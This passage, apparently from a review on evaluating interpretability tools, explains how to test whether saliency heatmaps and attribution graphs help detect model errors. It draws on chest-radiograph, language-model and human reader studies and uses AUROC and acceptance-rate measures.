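Neuronpedia, the website whose feature labels Chen examined, also lets people generate attribution graphs for their own prompts without using their own computing power. Lindsey and colleagues counted more than 7,000 such graphs at the time of their report. One is a graph of how the small open model Gemma-2-2B completes "The state containing Dallas has its capital in". It has a path from "Dallas" through "Texas" features to "say Austin", and a shortcut straight from Dallas to Austin.

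A graph of the model's internal steps records a single run. Lindsey and colleagues compare it to an execution trace, which can show how a model added 57 and 39 but not how it adds numbers in general. Generating the graph doesn't test whether it is accurate. In the published case studies, researchers ran separate intervention experiments to test that, and a graph that a visitor has just generated may not have been tested at all.

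How well a user can check the graph depends largely on how much of the underlying evidence the interface shows. In the interface Anthropic released with its paper, users can click on a node to see text that activates the feature, both strongly and weakly, and the tokens the feature promotes. They can also group nodes themselves. This lets them check a label or a grouping, but not find out why the model attended to a particular word.

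Before relying on a Neuronpedia graph, a reader should find out which transcoders produced it, because the same prompt can have a replacement score of 0.61 with one kind and 0.37 with another. The reader can then trace the strongest paths back from the answer to see whether they end at words in the prompt or at error nodes. For the Dallas prompt, the reader can also suppress the "Texas" features in Gemma itself. If "Austin" becomes much less likely, the path through Texas matters. If the answer hardly changes, the model may be relying on the shortcut, and the two-step explanation would be misleading even though both steps appear in the graph.

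## Testing whether the display tells right decisions from wrong ones

A display can match the model's computation and still look the same whether the model's answer is right or wrong, as the beagle's ear did. Before recruiting users, an evaluator can check for this with decisions whose correct answers are known.

### Scoring a display as an error detector

The evaluator first turns each display into a number. For a heatmap, this could be the share of attribution that falls on the relevant object, and for an attribution graph, the length of its longest path. The evaluator must be able to compute the number without using the right answer, because the user won't know it.

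The next step is to check whether the score ranks right decisions above wrong ones. The usual measure is the failure-detection AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), written AUROC_f. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right decision has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance. A value well below 0.5 means that high scores tend to go with errors.

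Suppose a score puts five decisions in this order, from highest to lowest: right, wrong, right, right, wrong. They form six pairs of one right and one wrong decision. The right one ranks higher in four of them, so AUROC_f is 4/6, or 0.67.

A risk-coverage curve describes the same ranking for a user who accepts the highest-scoring decisions and sends the rest for review. Coverage is the share of decisions the user accepts, and risk is the share of accepted decisions that are wrong. In the example, accepting one, two, three, four or all five decisions gives risks of 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and 2/5. Their average, the area under the curve (AURC), is 0.30, and lower is better. A random order would average 0.40, the overall error rate. AURC therefore depends on how often the model is wrong, so comparing two scores by AURC is fair only when both rank the same decisions.

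A display could do well on both measures just by repeating the model's confidence. To check for this, the evaluator fits one formula that predicts correctness from confidence alone and another that also includes the display's number. The display is useful as an error detector only if the second formula predicts correctness better on decisions not used in the fitting.

### Chest radiographs at three sites

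Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, ran this test on two models, a convolutional network (DenseNet-121) and a vision transformer (ViT-B/16). They trained both on radiographs from the NIH Clinical Center in the United States and tested them on radiographs from other NIH patients, from Stanford Hospital and from two hospitals in Hanoi. Each model made 303,768 decisions, each about whether one radiograph showed one finding, such as pneumonia or an enlarged heart, from a list of up to 12. The main analysis covered flags, meaning decisions in which the model reported a finding. Between 47% and 66% of flags were wrong, depending on the model and site.

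To turn a heatmap into a number, they computed its anatomical enrichment:

*E* = (share of attribution inside the chest region) / (share of the image that the region covers)

If the chest region covers 50% of the image and contains 80% of the attribution, *E* is 80/50 = 1.6. Attribution spread evenly over the image gives an *E* of 1. Hospitals frame the chest differently, and without dividing by the region's size, a tighter frame alone would raise the score.

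The main measure of confidence was the margin *m*, the distance between the model's score and the threshold for reporting a finding. Chapagai and colleagues also used *g*, the amount by which the prediction changed when they mirrored the radiograph. They combined these with enrichment in a logistic regression:

predicted chance of being correct = σ(γ₀ + γ₁*m* + γ₂*g* + γ₃*E*)

σ is a function that converts any number into a probability, and the γs are weights. They fitted the weights on half of the NIH test patients, once with the enrichment term and once without. They then applied both versions, without refitting, to the other half and to the external hospitals, much as a hospital would use a finished product.

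| Flags from | AUROC_f, margin | AUROC_f, enrichment | Change from adding enrichment (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, NIH | 0.646 | 0.484 | +0.002 (−0.001 to 0.005) |
| DenseNet, Stanford | 0.607 | 0.487 | −0.009 (−0.021 to 0.004) |
| DenseNet, Hanoi | 0.685 | 0.618 | −0.023 (−0.032 to −0.016) |
| ViT, NIH | 0.660 | 0.524 | 0.000 (−0.002 to 0.002) |
| ViT, Stanford | 0.656 | 0.536 | +0.005 (0.000 to 0.010) |
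| ViT, Hanoi | 0.681 | 0.522 | +0.002 (−0.004 to 0.007) |

Adding enrichment never raised AUROC_f by more than 0.011, even at the upper ends of the confidence intervals. The same limit held when the model reported no finding.

Of DenseNet's 1,160 flags in Hanoi, 56.6% were false. Keeping only the half with the largest margins lowered the false-flag rate to 42.1% (about 244 of 580), whereas keeping the half with the highest enrichment lowered it only to 50.3% (about 292 of 580). Confidence is also a modest signal, since selecting by margin discards roughly a third of the correct flags. At NIH, selecting by enrichment was slightly worse than keeping every flag.

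These heatmaps had passed the weight-randomization test. When Chapagai and colleagues randomized only the part of each network that produces the final scores, the new Grad-CAM maps barely correlated with the originals (0.03 for DenseNet and −0.13 for ViT). The original maps depended on what the models had learned, but they still didn't reveal the models' errors. Passing this test is therefore no evidence that a method's heatmaps will help anyone notice a wrong decision.

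### A signal that reversed between hospitals

For DenseNet, enrichment made the detector worse in Hanoi. At NIH, flags with more concentrated maps were wrong slightly more often than other flags at the same confidence, so the regression gave enrichment a small negative weight (−0.07). In Hanoi, such flags were right more often, so the negative weight lowered the detector's scores for flags that deserved more reliance. LIME and SHAP maps changed in the same direction between the two sites, so the reversal isn't specific to Grad-CAM.

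Much of it probably comes from the mix of findings. In Hanoi, the median enrichment was 1.94 for enlarged-heart flags and 1.33 for infiltration, a hazy area in the lung. If most of the heart flags at a hospital are right and most of the infiltration flags are wrong, high enrichment will predict correctness across all flags, even if it doesn't predict correctness within either finding. The relation will reverse at a hospital where the heart flags are usually wrong and the infiltration flags are usually right. When Chapagai and colleagues looked at each finding separately, the median AUROC_f for DenseNet's enrichment was close to chance, at 0.51 at NIH and 0.53 in Hanoi.

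Chapagai and colleagues also refitted the weights with labelled cases from each hospital. This made the Hanoi weight positive (0.35) but didn't reliably improve the detection of wrong flags at any site. It did raise AUROC_f for missed findings, by 0.024 to 0.052, in three of the four comparisons at external hospitals. A missed finding tends to have concentrated evidence that falls just short of the threshold, so high enrichment is a warning here. A hospital would need its own labelled cases to benefit from refitting, and they argue that such cases are better used to adjust the thresholds and confidence scores.

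### Why a class activation map isn't independent evidence

In networks like DenseNet, there is an exact relation between the heatmap and the score it is supposed to explain. The last step averages each channel *Aₖ* over all positions and takes a weighted sum:

*z* = *b* + Σₖ *wₖ* × (average of *Aₖ* over all positions)

Here *z* is the class score, *b* is a constant, and *wₖ* is the weight of channel *k* for that class. A class activation map applies the same weights at each position (*u*, *v*) without averaging:

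*M*(*u*,*v*) = Σₖ *wₖAₖ*(*u*,*v*)

Adding up the map over all *N* positions therefore gives back the score:

Σ *M*(*u*,*v*) = *N*(*z* − *b*)

For example, a map with four positions might have values of 5, 2, 1 and 0. Their average is 2, so the score is 2 above the constant. Moving the 5 to another position wouldn't change the score. For this kind of network, a Grad-CAM heatmap is the same map with its negative values set to zero, apart from a scaling factor. The map's total strength is therefore the class score in another form, and a user who treats a strong heatmap as a second reason to believe a confident flag is counting the same evidence twice.

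Enrichment depends only on the location of the evidence, which adds information beyond the margin. Among flags, the correlation between enrichment and the margin was never stronger than 0.15 in either direction, so enrichment didn't fail because it repeated the margin. More likely, it failed because confident false flags also come from strong evidence in the chest, such as a shadow that resembles a tumour. The vision transformer has no averaging step of this kind, and its heatmaps did no better.

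### Limits of the radiograph study

Enrichment is a coarse measure. Fewer than 3% of DenseNet's flags had an enrichment below 1, and a heatmap that highlights the wrong lung can score as well as one that highlights the correct one. The study is good evidence against relying on whether the model "looked at the chest", but a finer measure might work better. Chapagai and colleagues mention one they didn't test, disagreement between explanation methods.

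The NIH labels came from text mining of written reports and contain errors. Some flags that count as false at NIH are probably real findings missing from the labels, and these errors may have distorted the weights fitted there. The labels at the external hospitals came from the consensus of three or five radiologists, so the lack of improvement there is more convincing.

No radiologists took part in the test of error detection. A radiologist might recognize that a highlighted patch is the shadow of a rib, which enrichment can't measure. Experiments with clinicians reading the images would be needed to show whether they do this often enough to make better decisions.

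### Predicting errors from attribution graphs

Attribution graphs have done better on this kind of test. In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025) built a graph for each step of the language model Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's written solutions to reasoning problems. They summarized each graph with numbers, such as how many features were active, how strongly they influenced the output, and how densely they were connected. They then trained a classifier to predict from these numbers whether the step was wrong.

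They compared it with ten baselines. Five used the model's output scores, three tracked how its activations changed from layer to layer, and two were probes, small classifiers trained on the activations. GSM8K is a set of school math word problems.

| Task | Best baseline, AUROC | Graph classifier trained on the same task | Graph classifier trained on one of the other two tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
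| Boolean logic | 0.588 | 0.759 | 0.616 (arithmetic), 0.458 (GSM8K) |
| Arithmetic | 0.765 | 0.925 | 0.696 (Boolean), 0.551 (GSM8K) |
| GSM8K | 0.626 | 0.702 | 0.570 (arithmetic), 0.444 (Boolean) |

The graph classifier beat every baseline on the task it was trained on. On a new task, it did worse than the best baseline in five cases out of six, and in two of them its score fell below 0.5. A classifier trained on all three tasks did about as well on arithmetic and GSM8K as the classifiers trained on each task alone, so one detector can cover several kinds of error if it is trained on labelled examples of each. But these results give little reason to expect it to work on kinds of problems missing from its training data. As with the hospitals, a pattern that indicates errors in one setting can be unrelated to errors in another, or even indicate correct answers.

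The comparison with confidence scores is slightly confounded because the list of numbers includes the model's own output probability. When Zhao and colleagues removed the group containing that probability, the AUROC on arithmetic fell from 0.925 to 0.896, still well above the best baseline. The rest of the graph therefore seems to contain information that the confidence scores lack.

As with label scores for rare features, a classifier with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms when errors are rare. Only 0.2% of the Boolean steps were wrong. With the threshold set to catch 95% of those errors, the classifier also flagged 79% of the correct steps. Out of 100,000 steps, it would catch 190 of the 200 wrong ones but also flag about 79,000 correct ones, so roughly one flagged step in 400 would be wrong.

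A person probably couldn't spot these errors by looking at a graph, either. When Zhao and colleagues plotted the graphs' numbers in two dimensions, the wrong steps fell within the area of the correct ones. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026), an analysis of 57 failures on realistic benchmarks, no single structural measure sorted the failures into clearly separate kinds. The classifier combines many weak signals. An interface could report the combination as a score, but a user can't be expected to read it off a picture.

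In one case, the graph did help explain an error. Given 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), the model correctly computed 5 + 9 = 14 but then multiplied 14 by 7 too early. The classifier flagged the step, and Zhao and colleagues traced the warning to a strongly active feature associated with multiplication. When they set that feature to zero, the model added 7 first and reached the right answer, 147. They present this as a proof of concept and say the whole method takes too much computation to be a practical checker.

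*Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (Guo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) used attribution graphs to study a language model that answers questions from retrieved documents. Graphs for right answers tended to have longer paths and denser connections, while a few nodes dominated the graphs for wrong answers. A detector trained on these graphs was on average 11.53% more accurate across three sets of questions than the only baseline, which was asking the model whether its answer was correct.

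This evidence is weaker than it sounds. The detector learned from 500 labelled examples per set, while the baseline had no training. Guo and colleagues describe the answers they want to detect as "unfaithful", but they labelled each answer by whether another language model judged it correct. They built each test set so that half the answers were wrong, and they don't report testing any detector on a set of questions other than its own. *CodeCircuit* (2026) extends the approach to computer code written by language models, which raises the same question of whether a detector works outside its own set.

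How good an internal signal looks depends largely on the baseline it is compared with. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) compares probes with scores based on sampling several answers from the model. The best probe's AUROC was higher than the best sampling score's by at least 0.367 in all 12 combinations of model and dataset, with a median gap of 0.453. But since an AUROC can't exceed 1, the best sampling score must have been about 0.55 or lower in at least half of the combinations, which is close to guessing. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) uses the model's output confidence as the baseline instead, and confidence beat the probes in six of the seven models with more than 410 million parameters. Developers who claim that a display detects errors should compare it with the strongest confidence score available for the same task.

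### Shen's argument for testing instead of interpretability

If confidence often works as well as a look inside the model, trust may not require interpretability. In *Trust in AI*, Shen (2022) argues that interpretability is neither necessary nor sufficient for trust, and that black-box interaction is both. Black-box interaction means being able to run the model at will without seeing inside it. He points out that doctors trust electrocardiogram machines without knowing how they work.

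The argument takes up Jacovi and colleagues' idea of trust in a contract and makes it measurable:

1. An AI system is a function that turns inputs into outputs. If its random seed counts as an input, the same input always gives the same output.
2. A contract specifies a kind of data, one or more measurable properties of the system's behaviour on that data, and a standard for success.
3. Someone who can run the system on any data can measure any such property.
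4. Running the system is therefore sufficient for judging whether it deserves trust, and seeing inside it isn't necessary.

Shen expresses trustworthiness as a probability, P(the system fulfils the contract | *B*), where *B* is the available set of "behaviour certificates". Each certificate pairs a piece of evidence with a conclusion about how the system behaves. For example, an error rate on a test set supports a conclusion about the error rate on similar data. On this view, an explanation contributes to trust only by supporting such a conclusion.

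Shen argues by analogy with software that interpretability isn't sufficient and that running the system is necessary. Programmers can trust a very simple program after reading its code, but they test a complicated one. Shen accepts that inspection can be enough for simple models and contracts, so he claims only that running the system is necessary for "many real problems", which is more modest than his title and easier to defend.

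The argument depends mostly on the third step. Someone who can run a model may still lack the right inputs, the correct answers to compare the outputs with, or the time to run enough tests. Shen acknowledges that the effort can be enormous, and that evaluators without data from the conditions of use can only infer how the model will behave. He mentions that people wrongly expected early medical models that did well at one hospital to do well at another.

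### Rare failures and changed conditions

Rare failures are difficult to assess with black-box testing because it takes so many tests. If a model passes *n* independent tests without a failure, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about 3/*n*. Showing that it fails less than once in 100,000 cases would take about 300,000 tests without a failure, all drawn from the conditions in which people will use it. None of the 3,000 radiographs in the Hanoi test set showed edema (fluid in the lungs), so running the models on the whole set could not measure how often they miss edema there.

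When conditions change, testing on new data works well if the relevant cases are available. DenseNet detected 42.4% of edema cases at NIH but only 0.8% (1 of 121) at Stanford with the same threshold. It still ranked Stanford radiographs with edema above those without it fairly well (an AUROC of 0.83), so the threshold was the main problem. Ten labelled edema cases from Stanford would probably have been enough to reveal this, because a model that detects 42.4% of cases would miss ten in a row only about 0.4% of the time. NIH test results couldn't have revealed it, and the heatmaps gave no usable warning of individual errors. This supports Shen's preference for evidence about behaviour, provided the evidence comes from where people will use the model.

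The results on attribution graphs fit his view less well. Zhao and colleagues got information about errors from inside the model that none of their output-based scores provided. Someone with the correct answers could have found the same errors by checking the outputs, so this doesn't refute the claim that interpretability is unnecessary. But a user facing a single new answer doesn't have the correct one, so an internal signal might be useful. Zhao and colleagues still had to run the model on thousands of labelled steps to find out which tasks their signal worked on and which it didn't, so black-box testing remained necessary.

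*Will We Trust What We Don't Understand?* reports an experiment on how people come to trust AI. Telling people how the predictions had turned out raised their trust more reliably than making the model interpretable, which is consistent with Shen's emphasis on observed behaviour. Neither improved their performance on the task more than minimally, so the extra trust was of little practical use.

Shen himself sees a role for interpretability in finding weaknesses, especially when data are scarce. In his example, an analysis suggests that an image classifier recognizes chocolate sauce by the spoons that often appear with it. That is a good reason to doubt the classifier on pictures without spoons, whereas dozens of reassuring explanations wouldn't establish that it works. The analysis could be wrong, since heatmaps sometimes highlight cues that a model doesn't use, but the evaluator can use it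 to decide which pictures to collect. A few dozen photographs of sauce without spoons, and of spoons without sauce, would test the suspicion directly, while a random sample might need to be very large to include enough of either.

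## Testing whether people judge decisions better with the display

Information about errors is useful only if people act on it. Researchers test this with a reader study, named after the radiologists who "read" images. Participants judge cases with and without the display, and the researchers, who know the correct answers, compare their decisions. People may notice things that a simple score misses, so the test is worth running even when an automatic measure of the display has failed.

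### How accuracy can hide a loss of error detection

Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question about each of 100 cases and gets 80 right. Readers see each answer and either accept it or give the opposite one. Adding the display raises the share of right answers they accept from 85% to 95%, and the share of wrong answers they accept from 50% to 80%.

| | Without the display | With the display | Accepting everything |
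|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (of 80) | 68 | 76 | 80 |
| Wrong answers rejected (of 20) | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| Correct decisions (of 100) | 78 | 80 | 80 |

With the display, readers' accuracy rises by 2 points, but a developer who looked only at accuracy would miss that they now catch 4 of the model's 20 errors instead of 10. Readers would be just as accurate if they accepted every answer without looking at the case.

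To see both effects, researchers have to record two acceptance rates. *R* is the share of right outputs that readers accept, and *W* is the share of wrong outputs that they accept. *W* measures over-reliance. Rejecting a right output is the opposite mistake, which Visser and colleagues call disuse. If the model is right in a share *p* of cases, then for a yes-or-no task:

accuracy = *p* × *R* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *W*)

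In the example, the display adds 10 points to *R* and 30 points to *W*, so it raises accuracy only if the model is right more than 75% of the time. At a hospital where the same model is right in 60% of cases, the display would lower readers' accuracy from 71% to 65% if they behaved the same way. That hospital couldn't predict this drop from a study that reports only accuracy.

One kind of mistake may also be worse than the other. With the display, people reject 8 fewer right answers but accept 6 more wrong ones. If accepting a wrong answer is more than a third worse than rejecting a right one, the display does more harm than good, even though it raises accuracy.

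Both rates together also show whether readers are telling right answers from wrong ones or just accepting more of everything. The simplest measure is *R* − *W*, which is zero for someone who accepts answers at random. Here it falls from 35 to 15 percentage points. Because this difference also shrinks when people accept nearly everything, psychologists often use another measure:

*d′* = *z*(*R*) − *z*(*W*)

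The function *z* converts a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve, assuming that readers' impressions of right and wrong answers vary equally widely. In the example, *d′* falls from 1.04 to 0.80, so the display has made readers worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, as well as more willing to accept answers.

Visser and colleagues argue that the aim is to prevent reliance if, and only if, relying would be wrong. A good display therefore lowers *W* without lowering *R* much, whereas a display that only made people more suspicious would lower both.

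### Choosing the cases and the comparison groups

A study needs enough wrong decisions to measure *W*. If the model is right 80% of the time and each participant judges 20 cases, only about 4 will be errors. Researchers can add more, but participants who see many errors may become more suspicious than they would be at work. The formula above can adjust the accuracy to a realistic mix of cases, but it can't correct for that added suspicion. The study also needs enough different errors. If fifty people judge the same 4 errors, they produce 200 judgements, but the result may not hold for other errors.

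To isolate the display's contribution, a study should include four groups:

1. readers who see only the case;
2. readers who also see the model's output;
3. readers who see the output and the model's confidence;
4. readers who see the output, the confidence and the display.

Without the third group, a display could look useful just because it reveals the model's confidence. Comparison with the first group shows whether the model helps at all.

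Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, added a control missing from earlier studies. They showed some participants a map that marks visually striking parts of the image without using the model. If people do as well with this map as with an explanation of the model, they are benefiting from having something highlighted, or from looking more closely, rather than from information about the model.

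Researchers must also decide whether each person should see both conditions. Colin and colleagues used separate groups, because people who always judge images without explanations first may improve through practice by the time they see the explanations. The alternative is to ask each person about the same case twice, which shows which answers change. In *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, a survey about collapsed lungs, participants judged 20 radiographs. They first said whether they saw a collapsed lung, then looked at the same image with the software's annotation and said whether they would order a CT scan. The second question asked them to report the software's influence themselves, for example that it "made me drop the CT". People may misjudge what changed their minds, and some would change their answer after any second look. A group that looks twice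 without the annotation would show how often a second look alone changes answers.

Agreement with a wrong output isn't always over-reliance, because the reader might have made the same mistake alone. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, one concern was that physicians would submit diagnoses that matched wrong AI suggestions they could see. To interpret a count of these matches, researchers need to know how often unassisted physicians give the same wrong diagnosis. If each person answers before and after seeing the model's output, researchers can count how often someone replaced a correct answer with the model's wrong one.

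Participants' confidence in their own judgement is worth recording before they see the output. Visser and colleagues cite research in which operators didn't use automation if they trusted it less than they trusted themselves. Two readers may therefore respond differently to the same display if one is more sure of their own diagnosis.

### Clinicians and a systematically biased model

In a 2023 trial, Jabbour and colleagues tested whether heatmaps keep a bad model from misleading clinicians. The 457 participants were hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and a chest radiograph, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause.

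Each clinician judged two cases without AI, three with predictions from a standard model, and three with predictions from a model with a systematic bias. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see heatmaps with the predictions and 231 to see the predictions alone. Without AI, the clinicians' diagnostic accuracy was 73.0%.

| Change in accuracy, in percentage points (95% interval) | Prediction alone | Prediction and heatmap |
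|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

With the biased model, clinicians who saw heatmaps were 2.3 points more accurate than those who didn't, but the 95% interval ran from −2.7 to 7.2, so the difference could be due to chance. The trial doesn't rule out a modest benefit, but even a 7.2-point gain would have recovered less than two thirds of the accuracy lost to the biased model.

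According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the heatmaps showed that the biased models were using irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Unlike a user of the floppy-ear interface, a clinician could in principle have seen that the highlighted area had nothing to do with pneumonia, but most of the harm remained.

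This is strong evidence against relying on heatmaps alone as a safeguard, because it comes from a randomized trial with working clinicians. But the clinicians judged written cases rather than treating patients, and each saw only three predictions from a biased model, which gave them little chance to notice a pattern.

### Learning to predict a classifier

Colin and colleagues tested whether heatmaps help people understand how a model behaves in general. Participants first studied images with a classifier's answers and, in most groups, heatmaps. They then saw new images without heatmaps and predicted what the classifier would answer, whether or not that answer was correct.

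The test leaves out the heatmaps because a heatmap that gave away the classifier's answer would let people score perfectly without having learned anything about how it works. Colin and colleagues define "utility" as the accuracy of the people who trained with explanations divided by the accuracy of those who trained without them. A value above 1 means the explanations helped.

They recruited 1,150 people online and tested six heatmap methods on three tasks. In the first, a classifier told huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. In the second, a classifier sorted leaves that non-experts find hard to tell apart. The third used images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and the classifier had misclassified half of the images used. Each condition had 30 participants per task, and the table gives averages over three test sessions.

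| Participants' accuracy | No explanation | Map that doesn't use the model | Grad-CAM | Range for all six methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Husky or wolf | 61.6% | 58.6% | 82.5% | 65.6–82.5% |
| Leaves | 75.2% | 76.7% | 82.6% | 79.6–85.0% |
| ImageNet | 59.9% | 56.1% | 53.7% | 53.7–60.0% |

Grad-CAM clearly helped on the huskies, raising accuracy by about 21 points. The map that didn't use the model didn't help, so people must have learned something from the areas the heatmaps highlighted. On the leaves, all six methods helped, but by less.

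On ImageNet, none of the methods gave a meaningful benefit, and Grad-CAM, the best method for huskies, had the lowest average. With only 30 people per condition, the order of the methods may be partly due to chance, but a method's success on one task is clearly a poor predictor of its success on another.

Faithfulness scores didn't predict which methods would help people. Colin and colleagues suggest this is because a complete list of the model's parameters would be perfectly faithful but useless to a person, while a simple picture might be easy to follow but misleading. Designers therefore still need to run a reader study even when a heatmap has done well in a removal test.

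These experiments tested whether people learned a rule, not whether they could catch a particular wrong answer. Someone who learns that a classifier relies on snow can predict its answer for a husky in the snow, and will probably distrust that answer. If a classifier makes mistakes for many reasons, as may happen on ImageNet, there may be no such rule to learn.

### Separating right and wrong predictions

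In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) studied individual predictions directly. They ran 19 online studies with 50 participants each, using photographs of birds and of other objects from ImageNet. They left out the class names so that participants had to use the explanations rather than their own knowledge.

The study compared Grad-CAM heatmaps with the displays of three models designed to be interpretable. BagNet is built so that the evidence in its heatmap adds up to its score. ProtoPNet matches parts of the photograph to small patches from training images, called prototypes. ProtoTree also uses prototypes, but arranges the comparisons in a decision tree.

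In the "agreement" task, participants saw one prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct.

| Display and images | Right predictions accepted (*R*) | Wrong predictions accepted (*W*) | *R* − *W*, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, birds | 72.4% | 67.2% | 5.2 |
| BagNet, birds | 75.6% | 57.6% | 18.0 |
| ProtoPNet, birds | 73.2% | 53.6% | 19.6 |
| ProtoTree, birds | 66.0% | 62.8% | 3.2 |
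| Grad-CAM, ImageNet | 70.8% | 55.2% | 15.6 |
| BagNet, ImageNet | 66.0% | 64.4% | 1.6 |

Participants accepted more than half of the wrong predictions in every study. BagNet's gap was much wider than Grad-CAM's on birds but much narrower on ImageNet. Results varied a lot between participants, so gaps of only a few points could be due to chance.

Kim, Meister and colleagues attribute the high acceptance of wrong predictions to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports an answer one already has. This is plausible, but the results do not show whether the displays caused people to accept wrong predictions, because the studies had no group without explanations. Participants were not shown class names, so such a group would have had no basis for judging the predictions.

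In the "distinction" task, participants saw the explanations for four possible classes side by side and chose the class they thought was correct. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. With Grad-CAM heatmaps for birds, they chose correctly in 71.2% of the cases the model got right, but only 26.4% of those it got wrong.

Participants also guessed which class the model had chosen. When the model was wrong, they identified its choice 53.6% of the time, about twice the rate expected by chance. Grad-CAM therefore gave them some information about the model's answer but almost none about the correct one. In ordinary use, people would already know the model's answer because the interface displays it.

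*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticizes *HIVE* for asking participants to rate vague qualities on fine scales. It also points out that the interface sorted prototypes by class and hid the activation values, which many part-prototype models use to reach a decision. Kim, Meister and colleagues had simplified the displays after pilot participants struggled with them. The results may therefore poorly predict how people would do with the original ProtoPNet and ProtoTree displays, but the objections about prototypes don't affect the Grad-CAM results.

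### What a trust rating measures

Asking people how much they trust a display is much easier than recording which decisions they accept. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) asked 65 graduate students with at least a year of experience in computer vision to rate how much they trusted heatmaps from three versions of an image classifier. One version had ordinary training, another had adversarial training, which uses images altered to fool the model, and the third combined adversarial training with a step that smooths the activations inside the network.

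Each student saw heatmaps for 20 images from all three versions and rated two statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The first was that the explanation gave enough information to understand the decision, and the second was "Based on this explanation, I trust the model's classification." Bhusal and colleagues also measured each version's accuracy on ordinary images.

| | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Adversarial training with smoothing |
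|---|---|---|---|
| Mean rating for enough information | 2.08 | 2.99 | 3.33 |
| Mean rating for trust | 2.02 | 3.08 | 3.14 |
| Accuracy on pictures of clothing | 89.9% | 79.9% | 80.3% |
| Accuracy on small photographs | 90.9% | 80.5% | 80.8% |

The students gave the lowest trust ratings to the version that made about half as many errors as the others, though their ratings may still have been right for the particular images they saw. Adversarial training also helps on images altered to cause errors, raising accuracy on the small photographs from 4.8% to 54.3%. But the students couldn't see the difference in error rates or this benefit in a heatmap of an ordinary image.

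In a side-by-side comparison, 58% of the students chose the smoothed heatmap as the easiest to understand, and some said it matched the object better. Clarity matters because people can't benefit from a display they don't understand. But a match with the object only suggests that a heatmap is plausible, and the study didn't measure whether clearer heatmaps helped anyone notice a wrong classification. Trust ratings would be more informative if researchers collected them separately for right and wrong outputs and checked whether the wrong outputs scored lower.

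In *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (Sunny, 2025), 15 participants used two models for loan decisions, one about 90% accurate and the other about 65%. Average trust rose from 2.98 without an explanation to 4.22 with an interactive one. Participants also accepted the less accurate model more readily when they could interpret or challenge its reasoning. With about four people per type of explanation, the results are too uncertain to generalize, but if the pattern is real, part of the increase in trust may be over-reliance.

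People may also like explanations that don't help them. Participants in *HIVE* rated their understanding of the method at 3.8 out of 5 after the task, then lowered it to 3.5 when they learned their scores. On average, they wanted a model without explanations to be 6.2% more accurate than one with explanations before they would prefer it in a low-risk setting, and 10.9% more accurate in a high-risk one.

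Bilgiç, Caramiaux and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Hallucinations*, showed heatmaps to 200 people and asked which class the model was focusing on. Participants answered more accurately and confidently when the researchers had corrected the heatmaps for overlap between the meanings of words. They also rated the corrected heatmaps as more trustworthy, but only after learning the correct class, which a user at work usually doesn't know. The study is good evidence that people could read the corrected heatmaps more easily, but it doesn't show that they could detect wrong decisions.

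### Why a convincing display can accompany a wrong answer

The overlap that Bilgiç and colleagues corrected helps explain why heatmaps for wrong answers look plausible. They studied models that represent both words and images as lists of numbers, or vectors. Related words have similar vectors, so the vector for "cat" can be split into a part that points in the direction of "dog" and a remainder. If the heatmap depends linearly on the word's vector, it splits in the same way:

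map for "cat" = cos θ × map for "dog" + map for the remainder

Here θ is the angle between the two vectors. Across the 1,000 class names in ImageNet, cos θ averaged 0.59. In a photograph that contains only a dog, the heatmap for "cat" therefore tends to include a weaker copy of the heatmap for "dog". A person who sees the animal highlighted may take this as support for the label "cat", although the heatmap for "dog" would highlight the same area. Some methods are only approximately linear, but the problem appeared in several kinds of model.

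Confirmation bias can add to the effect once people have read the label. Showing explanations for several answers side by side makes people consider alternatives, which is why Kim, Meister and colleagues designed the distinction task that way. But participants in that task still couldn't find the right answer when the model was wrong, so a better layout won't help if the heatmaps lack the necessary information.

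The effort of checking an explanation probably matters too. A full ProtoPNet explanation for one bird contains ten prototypes with their source images, heatmaps, similarity scores and weights. Even with a simplified version, participants took 13.6 minutes on average to complete a study, compared with 6.9 minutes for Grad-CAM. A busy person may find it quicker to identify the bird directly, or may accept the model's answer without checking it. A display is more likely to expose errors if checking it takes less work than solving the case without it.

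In Jabbour and colleagues' trial, a clinician who noticed highlighted bone still had to work out why the model was using that area, decide that it was irrelevant, and make the diagnosis without the model's help. Someone who didn't complete all of these steps could easily end up with the model's answer.

### When displays have helped

The husky experiment had several advantages that a single medical decision lacks. The classifier relied on one simple cue that anyone could recognize once a heatmap highlighted it. Participants saw a series of examples from the same model, so they could notice that the heatmaps kept marking the background. They also had time to learn the rule before having to use it.

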